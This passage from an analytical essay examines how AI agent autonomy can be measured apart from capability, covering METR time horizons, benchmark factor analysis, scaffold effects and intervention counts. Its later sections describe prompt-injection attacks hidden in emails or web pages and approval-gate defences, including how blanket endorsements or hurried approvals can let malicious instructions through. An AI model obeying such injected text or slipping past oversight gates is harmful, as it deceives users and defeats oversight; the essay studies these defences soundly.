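A longer horizon doesn't reduce people's work in proportion either. Kwa points out that an agent might need half as many interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. The suite can't test this because none of its tasks involves talking with a person. For the same reason, Kwa thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback.

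Real work seems to be harder than the benchmark. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program running a set of checks. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam predicted those horizons from the models' general capability scores, so part of the gap could be due to the prediction. Even so, a gap that large makes it hard to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company could hand over to an AI agent.

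The time horizon is more useful for the narrower question of what a model could do if someone removed the approvals, which it measures directly. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy also covers this possibility. In Morris and colleagues' account, capability sets an upper limit on autonomy, and the time horizon estimates that limit. A regulator could reasonably use it to decide which models would be worrying if they ran in a loop, but would need other evidence to find out which of them are running that way.

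### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR plots horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance, so readers may treat every doubling as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to test whether this is right.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks are never easier on average. They also gave each task its own difficulty, because two tasks of the same length may not be equally hard. When tested on tasks held back from the fitting, their two models predicted success better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 of the measures they used.

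They found that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for an AI, roughly as METR assumes over most of the range. But a 30-minute task is, on average, only slightly harder than a 2-minute one. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An invented example shows how a horizon can increase sharply across such a stretch. Suppose an agent's success rate falls in a straight line on METR's scale, from 52% on 2-minute tasks to only 48% on 30-minute tasks, which gives it a 50% horizon of about 8 minutes. A slightly better model scores two percentage points higher at every task length, succeeding on 54% of the 2-minute tasks and 50% of the 30-minute ones. Its horizon is therefore 30 minutes, nearly four times as long. On the steeper curve of the agent with the four-hour horizon, the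 same two points would add only about half an hour.

The second model fails nearly as often as the first at every task length in the range, so its fourfold longer horizon does not mean it can be trusted to act alone for four times as long. Conversely, where the curve is steep, a large gain in competence could lengthen the horizon only modestly.

The flat stretch matters mainly for older models. Nguyen and Fithian's corrections are largest for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Nobody knows what happens beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than the current ones may bring new flat or steep stretches, which METR's straight line would not show.

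They also take for granted that the tasks represent real work, that human time means the same thing from task to task, and that one number per AI and one per task describe performance well enough. A discriminant test would have to examine the last assumption.

### Looking for a second factor

Benchmark results seem well suited to the discriminant test, because researchers have scores for dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks. They usually use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain why the scores rise and fall together.

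Principal-component analysis is a closely related method that is easier to describe. Given a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, it finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. These sums are the components. A benchmark's loading on a component is the correlation between the benchmark's scores and that component.

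Imagine six benchmarks, three of agent work and three of mathematics. Any two of the same kind correlate at 0.9, and any two of different kinds at 0.6. Each benchmark then correlates at 1 with itself, 0.9 with two others and 0.6 with three. The first component explains

(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 6 = 77%

of the variation, and all six benchmarks have a loading of 0.88 on it. It describes how good a model is in general. The second explains

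(1 + 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6) / 6 = 17%

and here the agent benchmarks have loadings of +0.41 and the mathematics benchmarks −0.41. A model scores high on the second component if it is better at agent work than its general level would suggest. It would be tempting to call the first component capability and the second autonomy.

Work on real tables has mostly shown how strong the first factor is. Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each AI a single ability score, much as an exam board scores pupils on questions of varying difficulty. Rescaled to METR's units, these scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale). They were closer to METR's figures than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model were. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating general ability on its tasks all along. Both sets of figures come from the same passes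 and failures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does mean that expressing the results in hours adds almost no information about how the models compare.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, extended the single ability score to several benchmarks. They combined METR's tasks with real software bugs, machine-learning competitions, office work from 44 occupations and cybersecurity challenges, and estimated one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task. Among METR's tasks, estimated difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the time people needed. They used this relationship to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that nobody had timed. They also estimated that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

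Liu and colleagues' formula recovers an impressive amount with one ability score. But the formula allows for only one, so a second ability would be counted as noise or as the difficulty of particular tasks. A good one-factor fit is therefore weaker evidence for a single ability than a comparison with a two-factor version would be.

A capability score can predict a model's time horizon. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared general capability scores with METR's time horizons in April 2026, before METR had published a result for Claude Mythos. Among 14 recent models that reason at length before answering, the capability score accounted for 97.7% of the variation in horizons. Donahue predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, and METR later estimated at least 16 hours. Despite the title, Donahue explains that this figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not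 how long the model runs.

This is one forecast from a personal website, and many other forecasts would also have fallen within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models have improved at almost everything over the years, so any two scores will correlate strongly in a table that mixes old and new models. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. To find out whether a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another, a researcher has to compare models released at around the same time.

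Among the leading models of autumn 2026, the best model in one subject is not always the best in another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates versions for particular subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

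| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable scores higher in software engineering. A single ability score would rank the two models in the same order in every subject, so there must be a second dimension, even if it is small compared with the general improvement from year to year.

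### What a second factor would mean

Suppose a large analysis found a second component with software and other agent tasks at one end and mathematics and vision at the other. "Autonomy" would still be the wrong name for it if autonomy means freedom from human involvement. No human takes part in either the mathematics tests or the agent tests, so a component that separates them cannot reflect a difference in supervision.

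The component would more plausibly reflect one or more narrower skills. Agent tasks require a model to use tools, notice that a command has failed and keep track of what it has already tried, and a model can be good at all this without being especially good at mathematics. These skills contribute to self-sufficiency, so the component would be relevant to autonomy, but it would measure self-sufficiency only at a certain type of work, just as a mathematics score measures self-sufficiency at mathematics. The scaffold could also contribute to the component, because agent tasks depend on it more heavily.

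A company's training choices could produce the same pattern. If Anthropic trains its models mainly for programming and OpenAI puts more effort into mathematics, their models will end up at opposite ends of the component, as Fable and Astra do. Two models aren't enough to test this explanation, but with more, a researcher could subtract each company's average from its models' scores and repeat the analysis. The component would disappear if it reflected only the difference between companies. If it remained among models from the same company, it would look more like a skill that can vary independently.

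The two explanations overlap, since a model gets its skills from the company's training, but they have different consequences for anyone who wants a lasting measure. Skills that depend on each other will probably still go together in next year's models, while a contrast that exists only because two companies had different priorities may vanish if either changes them. A regulator who had written that contrast into a rule would then be relying on a meaningless score.

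A fair test of whether autonomy is distinct from capability would need measures on which human involvement varies, such as a product's design rating, the share of its actions that require approval, and the number of questions it asks. If these measures loaded highly on one component and benchmark scores had loadings near zero on it, there would be a good case for calling that component autonomy.

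Adding those columns is hard because a benchmark table has one row for each model. The AI Agent Index rates Claude Code anywhere from level 1 to level 4 depending on its settings, so the model it runs on has no single autonomy rating. The researcher would need a separate row for each configuration of each product, and would have to rerun the benchmarks for each one.

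## Experiments that change the scaffold around one model

A benchmark table with one row per model leaves out the scaffold as well as the permissions. When researchers run the same model on the same tasks in several scaffolds, its scores can differ by anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points or more. What the scaffold adds determines whether such a difference is one of autonomy, capability or both.

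### From a single reply to an agent

Suppose a user attaches a spreadsheet that names 12 lighthouses but contains no dates, and asks how many years separate the oldest lighthouse from the newest.

A model that gives a single reply cannot open the file. It can reply with a guess or a request for the user to paste in the names.

A reason-act loop, usually called ReAct, runs the model's commands and feeds back the results, as the server program did. The model also writes a line of reasoning before each command. It opens the file, which adds the 12 names to a transcript, and then searches for one lighthouse at a time, rewording any search that fails. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or steps. The transcript is the model's only memory of what it has done. If the scaffold deletes the oldest part to save space, the model may lose the names.

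A scaffold with a planner and an executor first asks the model to write a plan without any tools, then gives it the plan and the tools in a new transcript. The plan helps the model keep track of the goal and the required form of the answer during a long search. But the planner has not seen the data. If it wrongly assumes that a spreadsheet contains dates, for example, the plan will fail from the first step that uses them, and the executor will have to notice the mistake.

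| | Single reply | Reason-act loop | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Available at every step | Available to the executor only |
| Memory | The question | A growing transcript | The plan and a new transcript |
| Retries | Only if the user asks again | After any visible error | After any visible error, with the plan to return to |
| Stopping rule | The reply ends | An answer or a limit | An answer or a limit |
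| Possible approval gate | The user reads the reply before acting on it | Before each command | After the plan, before each command, or both |

An approval gate is a few lines of code that hold a command until somebody accepts it. In the lighthouse task, a gate before every command might require 14 approvals: one to open the file, 12 for the searches and one for the subtraction, whereas a gate after the plan would require only one. Two scaffolds can grant different amounts of autonomy just because their developers put the gate in different places.

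*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model plus its harness, and divides the harness into six parts that handle observations, context, the control loop, actions, stored state, and verification and governance. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight and approval gates as one dimension of harness design, alongside the loop. A developer who swaps scaffolds may change all of these at once.

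### Three scaffolds, five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace took 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, gave each model three attempts at every question in every scaffold, and registered predictions before collecting data. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, and another had a planner and an executor. The third had a planner, an "actor" that used the tools, and a rater that could send the work back for another round. None included a step for human approval.

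These are the Level 2 results, leaving out runs that a software fault ended early.

| Model | ReAct loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
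| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

GPT-5.5 ranks first in the ReAct loop, Opus with the rater, and Gemini with the planner and executor. Someone who tested only one scaffold would have attributed its ranking to the models alone.

Missing runs make the 28-point gap for Opus less certain. Of the 6,255 runs that Starace planned, 5,907 finished, and all the missing ones used Claude models. In 314 cases, the run ended because Anthropic's service returned an unexpected error code for a web page. This never happened in the ReAct loop, but it ended 43 of the 258 Level 2 runs of Opus with the rater. The gap for Opus is 14 points if those 43 runs are all counted as wrong and 31 if they are all counted as right. The 28-point figure leaves them out, which assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. But the error tended to occur after the scaffold had deleted earlier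 web addresses to save space, so these were probably long runs on hard questions, and the true gap is likely somewhat below 28.

The tools also differed, since the ReAct loop had a web browser in which the model could move from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search and a text editor. As Starace acknowledges, any comparison with the ReAct loop therefore mixes the effects of the order of work and the choice of tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools differ by only 1 point for Opus, so the browser could explain nearly all of Opus's gap between scaffolds. For Haiku they differ by 26 points, which the tools can't explain. One possibility is that Haiku writes poor plans, which the scaffold with a rater lets it revise.

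Starace predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold, reasoning that a capable model needs less help. At Level 1, the Claude models fit this prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Opus's gap may be small only because it already got more than 80% right in every scaffold and had little room to improve. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction.

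However, the rejection depends on the unequal tools. The Level 2 gaps between the two scaffolds with the same tools were 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the predicted order. The gap was 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini. Perhaps a strong model performs well with almost any order of work but still does worse with a bad set of tools. This is only a guess, because the study included just one weak model.

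Two other predictions did little better. Starace expected the scaffold with a rater to beat the ReAct loop at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, it clearly beat the loop only for the Claude models. Starace also expected the planner and executor to do especially well on questions with attached documents. They didn't, but there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already got all the Level 2 ones right in the ReAct loop.

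The number of steps an agent takes without supervision partly reflects how efficiently its scaffold works. At Level 2, the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls and 151 seconds per attempt, while the planner and executor averaged 6.4 calls and 93 seconds. Counting unsupervised steps would make the ReAct loop look more than three times as autonomous, even though both scaffolds ran without human involvement. The ReAct loop also got fewer answers right with four of the five models.

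### Large and small effects on other benchmarks

Some gaps are larger than Starace's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models on nine agent benchmarks. On a set of 50 software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% in a scaffold designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%, and the gap for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was nearly 48 points. A scaffold designed for software work would be expected to do better on software bugs, but the general-purpose results alone would have suggested that these models could barely do the job.

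Memory can matter as much as tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Using it cost less too, $19,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same rules repeatedly.

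Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own scaffold and 30.16% without it.

Other evidence of large effects is weaker. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each scaffold, once per task, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the paper presents them only as estimates.

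Two larger comparisons found much smaller effects. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 investment-banking jobs, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and scored the results against detailed checklists. Across three general-purpose scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. Time per job varied far more. GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes in one scaffold and 30 in another, and scored slightly lower in the slower one. Turn duration would therefore have nearly doubled with no gain in quality and no change in supervision.

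*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on a revised benchmark of 642 software tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line and cut off any command after 30 seconds, while the others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

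Those gaps were small partly because many of the tasks were easy. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added much. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a gap of 22 percentage points, and Kimi K3 solved 41 and 45. GLM-5.3 still hardly changed, solving 43 or 44. The banking scores also barely changed, but they were far below the maximum, so easy tasks can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that all three banking scaffolds could handle files, run code and call outside tools. The choice of scaffold seems to matter most when one scaffold lacks something the task requires, and much less otherwise.

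Changing the scaffold can affect models' rankings differently from their scores. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated how closely model rankings agree between two scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published scientific results. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

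Hardy and colleagues also compared how reliably a benchmark ranks complete systems (a model in a particular scaffold) with how reliably it ranks models in general. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for systems but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Adding tasks would hardly help, because more tasks in the same scaffold repeat the same bias. Even an infinite number would raise reliability for models on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. This is a problem for the discriminant test, because a researcher who correlates an autonomy measure with models' benchmark scores could get a different answer by choosing another scaffold.

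### Varying approvals and tools one at a time

In all of these comparisons, the agent acted without human approval. (In τ-bench, a second language model played the customer.) Granted autonomy therefore stayed the same while measured capability changed a good deal, which is half of what the manipulation test requires. The comparisons cannot show what happens when people start or stop approving the agent's actions.

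Outside a laboratory, an AI system's tools and its freedom to act without approval usually change together. For example, a company might replace a coding assistant that can only edit files, and asks before each edit, with an agent that can also run tests and never asks. If the success rate rises from 41% to 65%, either change or both could be responsible, though the company might credit only the removal of approvals. To separate the effects, it would have to try all four combinations of tools and approval rules on the same tasks with the same model. The figures below are invented.

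| | Approval before each action | No approval |
|---|---|---|
| Can edit files | 41% | 42% |
| Can edit files and run tests | 63% | 65% |

Running tests adds 22 or 23 points, and removing approval adds 1 or 2. The original comparison, between the top-left and bottom-right cells, could not have separated these effects. The results might also have shown that the effect of one change depends on the other. For instance, requiring approval might matter little when an agent can only edit files, but slow it badly once it tries to run a test after every change.

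The choice of approver also affects the results. In the accounts office, a researcher could score each proposed payment before the clerk saw it. This does not work for a long job, because a rejection at step 3 changes every later step. The researcher could instead run the gate first with a script that accepts everything. The script adds a pause but no judgement, so any change in success comes from the gate itself, perhaps because the agent runs out of time. A second run with a real reviewer would then show how much the reviewer's judgement contributes.

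Experiments should also hold constant the parts of the scaffold they aren't testing. Starace's results for Opus would be much easier to interpret if the ReAct loop had used the same web search as the other two scaffolds.

### Does autonomy belong to the model or the system?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that a benchmark score describes a model and scaffold together, and that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the choice of model accounted for about nine times as much variation as the choice of scaffold, whereas in the small τ-bench test the scaffold accounted for nearly four times as much as the model. These results also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers picked. Including one very weak model, for example, would make the choice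 of model look more important.

An experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound* gives a better reason to look at the whole system. Agents had to download trade records page by page from a deliberately unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. In the original scaffold, ordinary code did all of this, including retrying failed downloads, and seven models produced exactly the same correct list. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model had scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two leading models.

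Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then gave those decisions to the models. Four of the seven still produced a perfect list every time. GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. In a wider test, Llama's main failure was not submitting the records, although it could fetch most of them.

No person helped in either version. A system containing Llama was completely self-sufficient at this job with the original scaffold and useless with the bare tools. Self-sufficiency therefore belongs to the system, and a model has it only relative to a scaffold. The paper's rule is that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model made the decisions the claim is about. Otherwise, the score describes the system's performance.

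Granted autonomy belongs even more clearly to the system, since it consists of the gates and settings around the model. A developer can also train a model to ask before it deletes anything, and the model will take this habit into every scaffold. Such habits are worth measuring, but they differ from a permission rule such as a gate, which holds the command whatever the model outputs. Without a gate, the scaffold runs the command if the model fails to ask.

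Self-initiation cannot belong to the model alone either, because a set of weights does nothing until a program runs it.

The case for rating the model is stronger when the concern is what people could build with it, as in Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy. The relevant quantity is then the model's best result in any scaffold people can readily obtain. METR's time horizon roughly estimates this.

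Such a rating can go out of date even if the model stays the same. If the Strands figures are right, a tester who had only the 30% score would have badly underestimated what Claude Opus 5 could do with software that anyone can download. Training may reduce this problem. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards training models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors themselves, which should make their results depend less on the scaffold. Approval cannot move into the model in the same way, because the model would then be approving its own actions.

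A regulator would therefore need a record of the model's unsupervised results in several good scaffolds, with the test date, and a separate record of what each product built on the model may do without human approval.

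## Experiments that count human interventions

Nobody supervised the agents in the scaffold comparisons, so those results can't show how often an agent has to stop for a person. Counting interventions could measure this, but researchers count different events and divide them by different totals. The main experiments so far have also used software or an assumption in place of a person.

### What each formula leaves out

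*AI Agent Systems* (2026), Lassiter and Bent's survey of how developers build and test agents, gives two intervention rates: the share of tasks in which a person stepped in and the number of interventions per step. Both approving an action and undoing a mistake count as interventions, so a falling rate could mean looser approval rules or a better model. Neither formula includes success, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score of 0 if nobody intervenes. Unnecessary steps also lower the per-step rate. If an agent needs two approvals per task, taking 40 steps instead of 20 halves its rate.

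Both formulas count a one-click approval and an hour of repairs as one intervention each. To account for this, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides the number of steps the user takes by the number the agent takes. It also reports how often the agent resumes work after the user takes over. If two people each take over a travel booking once, one might correct a date and hand control back, while the other finishes the booking alone in 15 steps. Both bookings have one intervention, but these two measures distinguish them.

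The count can also depend on how readily the system asks for help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), which is about robot arms, defines an intervention rate as the average share of time steps at which the robot stops or requests help, and pairs it with the success rate achieved with those interventions. Some robots ask for help when their uncertainty passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes a robot ask less often and look more autonomous, but it may also fail more often. The paper therefore recommends reporting how the detector that triggers interventions works and what data the engineers used to calibrate it.

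Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a narrower count for agents that design and test molecules:

intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work can't continue until a person acts. Monitoring, inspecting results afterwards and holding an emergency stop do not count. This rule excludes most of the help an agent needs because it is incompetent, so the numerator comes close to measuring granted autonomy. The escalation trigger is a difficult case. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a rule that halts an agent only when a risk signal, such as an irreversible action, appears. It is unclear whether such a rule is part of the ordinary work if most runs never trigger it.

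The denominator still depends on competence. With one gate per project, an efficient agent that makes 10 consequential decisions has a rate of 10%, while a clumsy one that makes 50 has a rate of 2% and so looks more autonomous.

Li and colleagues also assign levels of autonomy, which depend more on competence. They call autonomy and competence distinct because a laboratory may authorize an agent to run experiments that it can't run reliably. But an agent earns a level only if it completes the relevant cycle of work and feedback without a mandatory gate, and does so with at least a chosen probability, so an authorized but unreliable agent would not earn it. AutoLabs, which writes and corrects laboratory protocols, misses the level for physical experiments because it has a mandatory gate, in which a person verifies each protocol before it runs.

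### The Autonomy Score for supply-chain agents

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, combine two rates into a single Autonomy Score:

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share on which it consulted someone. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and an organization can choose them to suit its priorities. An agent can raise its initiative rate by dividing up a goal that a person has set, so the rate does not measure self-initiation.

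Dividing the same work into smaller tasks inflates the score. Suppose an agent receives three goals and asks three questions. If it creates three tasks of its own, there are six tasks in total, so IR and CR are both 0.5 and the score with equal weights is 0.5. If it instead divides the work into 27 smaller tasks and asks the same three questions, IR is 0.9, CR is 0.1 and the score is 0.9, even though the person is just as involved.

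Trumpler and colleagues tested the score on the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another with delays. Language-model agents played all four companies for ten simulated weeks. The team ran 240 games using five versions of the agents' instructions, based on Feng and colleagues' user roles. A simulated user approved every request, so the researchers could count consultations without the answers influencing the agents.

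The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83. Few were low, even though in a fifth of the games the agent being tested was told to leave all decisions to the user. This suggests that instructions only weakly affect autonomy, or that the score is insensitive to them. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. For the factory and the wholesaler, the relationship was too uncertain to determine.

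Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is independent of capability. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they never compared a weaker model with a stronger one. Also, cost measures how well a company did in one game, which depends on its trading partners as well as its agent's capability. They also suggest that retailers may benefit from tighter human oversight, but the overseer in this experiment was a program that always agreed, so it could not have corrected a bad order. If the retailers' costs really did depend on the score, the agents' own behavior must have been the cause.

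### Counting approvals by policy

Another way to count interventions is to fix a rule for when an agent needs approval and apply it to everything the agent does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that might read malicious text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping that an agent will obey it. Many products guard against this by asking the user to approve every consequential action, such as a payment.

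Kolluri and colleagues use a more selective rule based on information-flow control, a method from computer security. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If a user asks an agent to pay a named person £50, the payment can go ahead without approval, because the decision rests only on the user's request. If the agent has to read a stranger's email to find out what to pay, the payment needs approval. For actions that send data to someone, the rule can also depend on whether the recipient is allowed to read it.

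The experiments use two measures. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of approvals needed on the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task. TCR@0 is the share of all tasks the agent completes without any approval, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with unlimited approvals.

Imagine two agents, C and D, that attempt the same ten tasks. Both complete tasks 1 to 7 and fail the other three.

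| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed on tasks 1 to 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| HITL load | 4 | 10 |
| TCR@0 | 40% | 10% |
| TCR@1 | 60% | 40% |
| TCR@2 | 70% | 60% |
| TCR@∞ | 70% | 70% |

Agents C and D are equally capable if someone is there to approve their actions, but if the user goes out for the afternoon, C finishes four jobs and D finishes one.

HITL load can be misleading on its own. An agent that completed only tasks 1 to 4, without approvals, would have a load of 0 and look more autonomous than C, although it failed six of the ten tasks. The load also ignores approvals requested during failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues justify this by saying that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting blocked actions, and a person would soon have noticed and stopped it. That is reasonable, but a real user would still have had to handle the first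 few requests.

### Changing only the approval rule

Kolluri and colleagues tested four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The table shows the average of five repetitions with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Design | TCR@∞ | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent, approval only if the policy check fails | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% |
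| FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |

(The paper's text gives smaller gaps in TCR@0 between the first three designs. Those gaps match its results for another model, o4-mini.)

The two basic agents differ only in the approval rule. Approvals fell by a third, from 48.2 to 32.4, and the completion rate stayed the same. This is the clearest pass of the manipulation test in any of the experiments, because measured human involvement changed while capability did not.

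However, the result was partly guaranteed, because no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals from records of what the agents did and assumed that a person would have granted every one, so the approval rule could not affect completion. The two basic agents have identical completion rates and identical variation between repetitions with all four models tested, which suggests that the researchers applied both rules to the same runs. Some real people would have been slow to answer and others would have rejected a correct action, so completion might have changed.

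The reverse manipulation, changing the model under a fixed rule, separates autonomy from capability less well. When every consequential action needs approval, replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o raises task completion from 62.5% to 72.2% and HITL load from 48.2 to 59.4. GPT-4o looks less autonomous, but mostly because it completes more tasks on which approvals are counted. Its load per completed task is only about 7% higher.

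FIDES and PRUDENTIA change how the agent works as well as the rule. FIDES hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner can tell a tool to forward the body of an email that the planner hasn't read, so its later decisions remain trusted. If the planner reads the hidden text, its later actions may need approval. PRUDENTIA adds instructions that explain the security policy, so the planner can look for a route that needs fewer approvals. It also lets the agent ask the user to endorse a whole document as trustworthy.

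Endorsement shows a weakness in counting approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Endorsing the email instead of approving each action separately reduces the count from ten interventions to one, but that one decision covers all ten actions. If the user overlooks a malicious instruction in the email, they won't have a chance to catch it at a later approval.

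PRUDENTIA's planning also adds steps. With o4-mini, it averaged 7.9 turns on banking tasks, compared with 2.6 for the basic agent with the policy check. Even if both designs had needed the same number of approvals, PRUDENTIA would have had about a third as many interventions per step.

On a second benchmark, WASP, the agents had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages that contained attackers' instructions. The basic agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, depending on the model and site, and PRUDENTIA needed none. PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. Kolluri and colleagues explain that the attackers' instructions often confused the basic agent, while PRUDENTIA's planner never saw them. Hiding the instructions from the planner raised both autonomy and task success, so the WASP results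 don't separate the two the way the change of approval rule on AgentDojo did.

These counts cover only the approvals needed for security. A policy check can establish that no stranger influenced a payment, but it can't detect whether the model misread the user's request and paid the wrong person. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method cannot replace human approval in general. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, so one approval that a reviewer has time to consider may prevent more harm than several hurried ones. An experiment that assumes the user always agrees can't measure either effect.

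### Does dividing by the completion rate remove competence?

TCR@0 depends on competence as well as on approvals, because a task the agent fails lowers the score even if the agent requested no approvals. One correction is to divide TCR@0 by TCR@∞, which gives the share of completed tasks that needed no approval. This share is 57% for Agent C and 14% for Agent D. The comparison is fair because both agents completed the same seven tasks.

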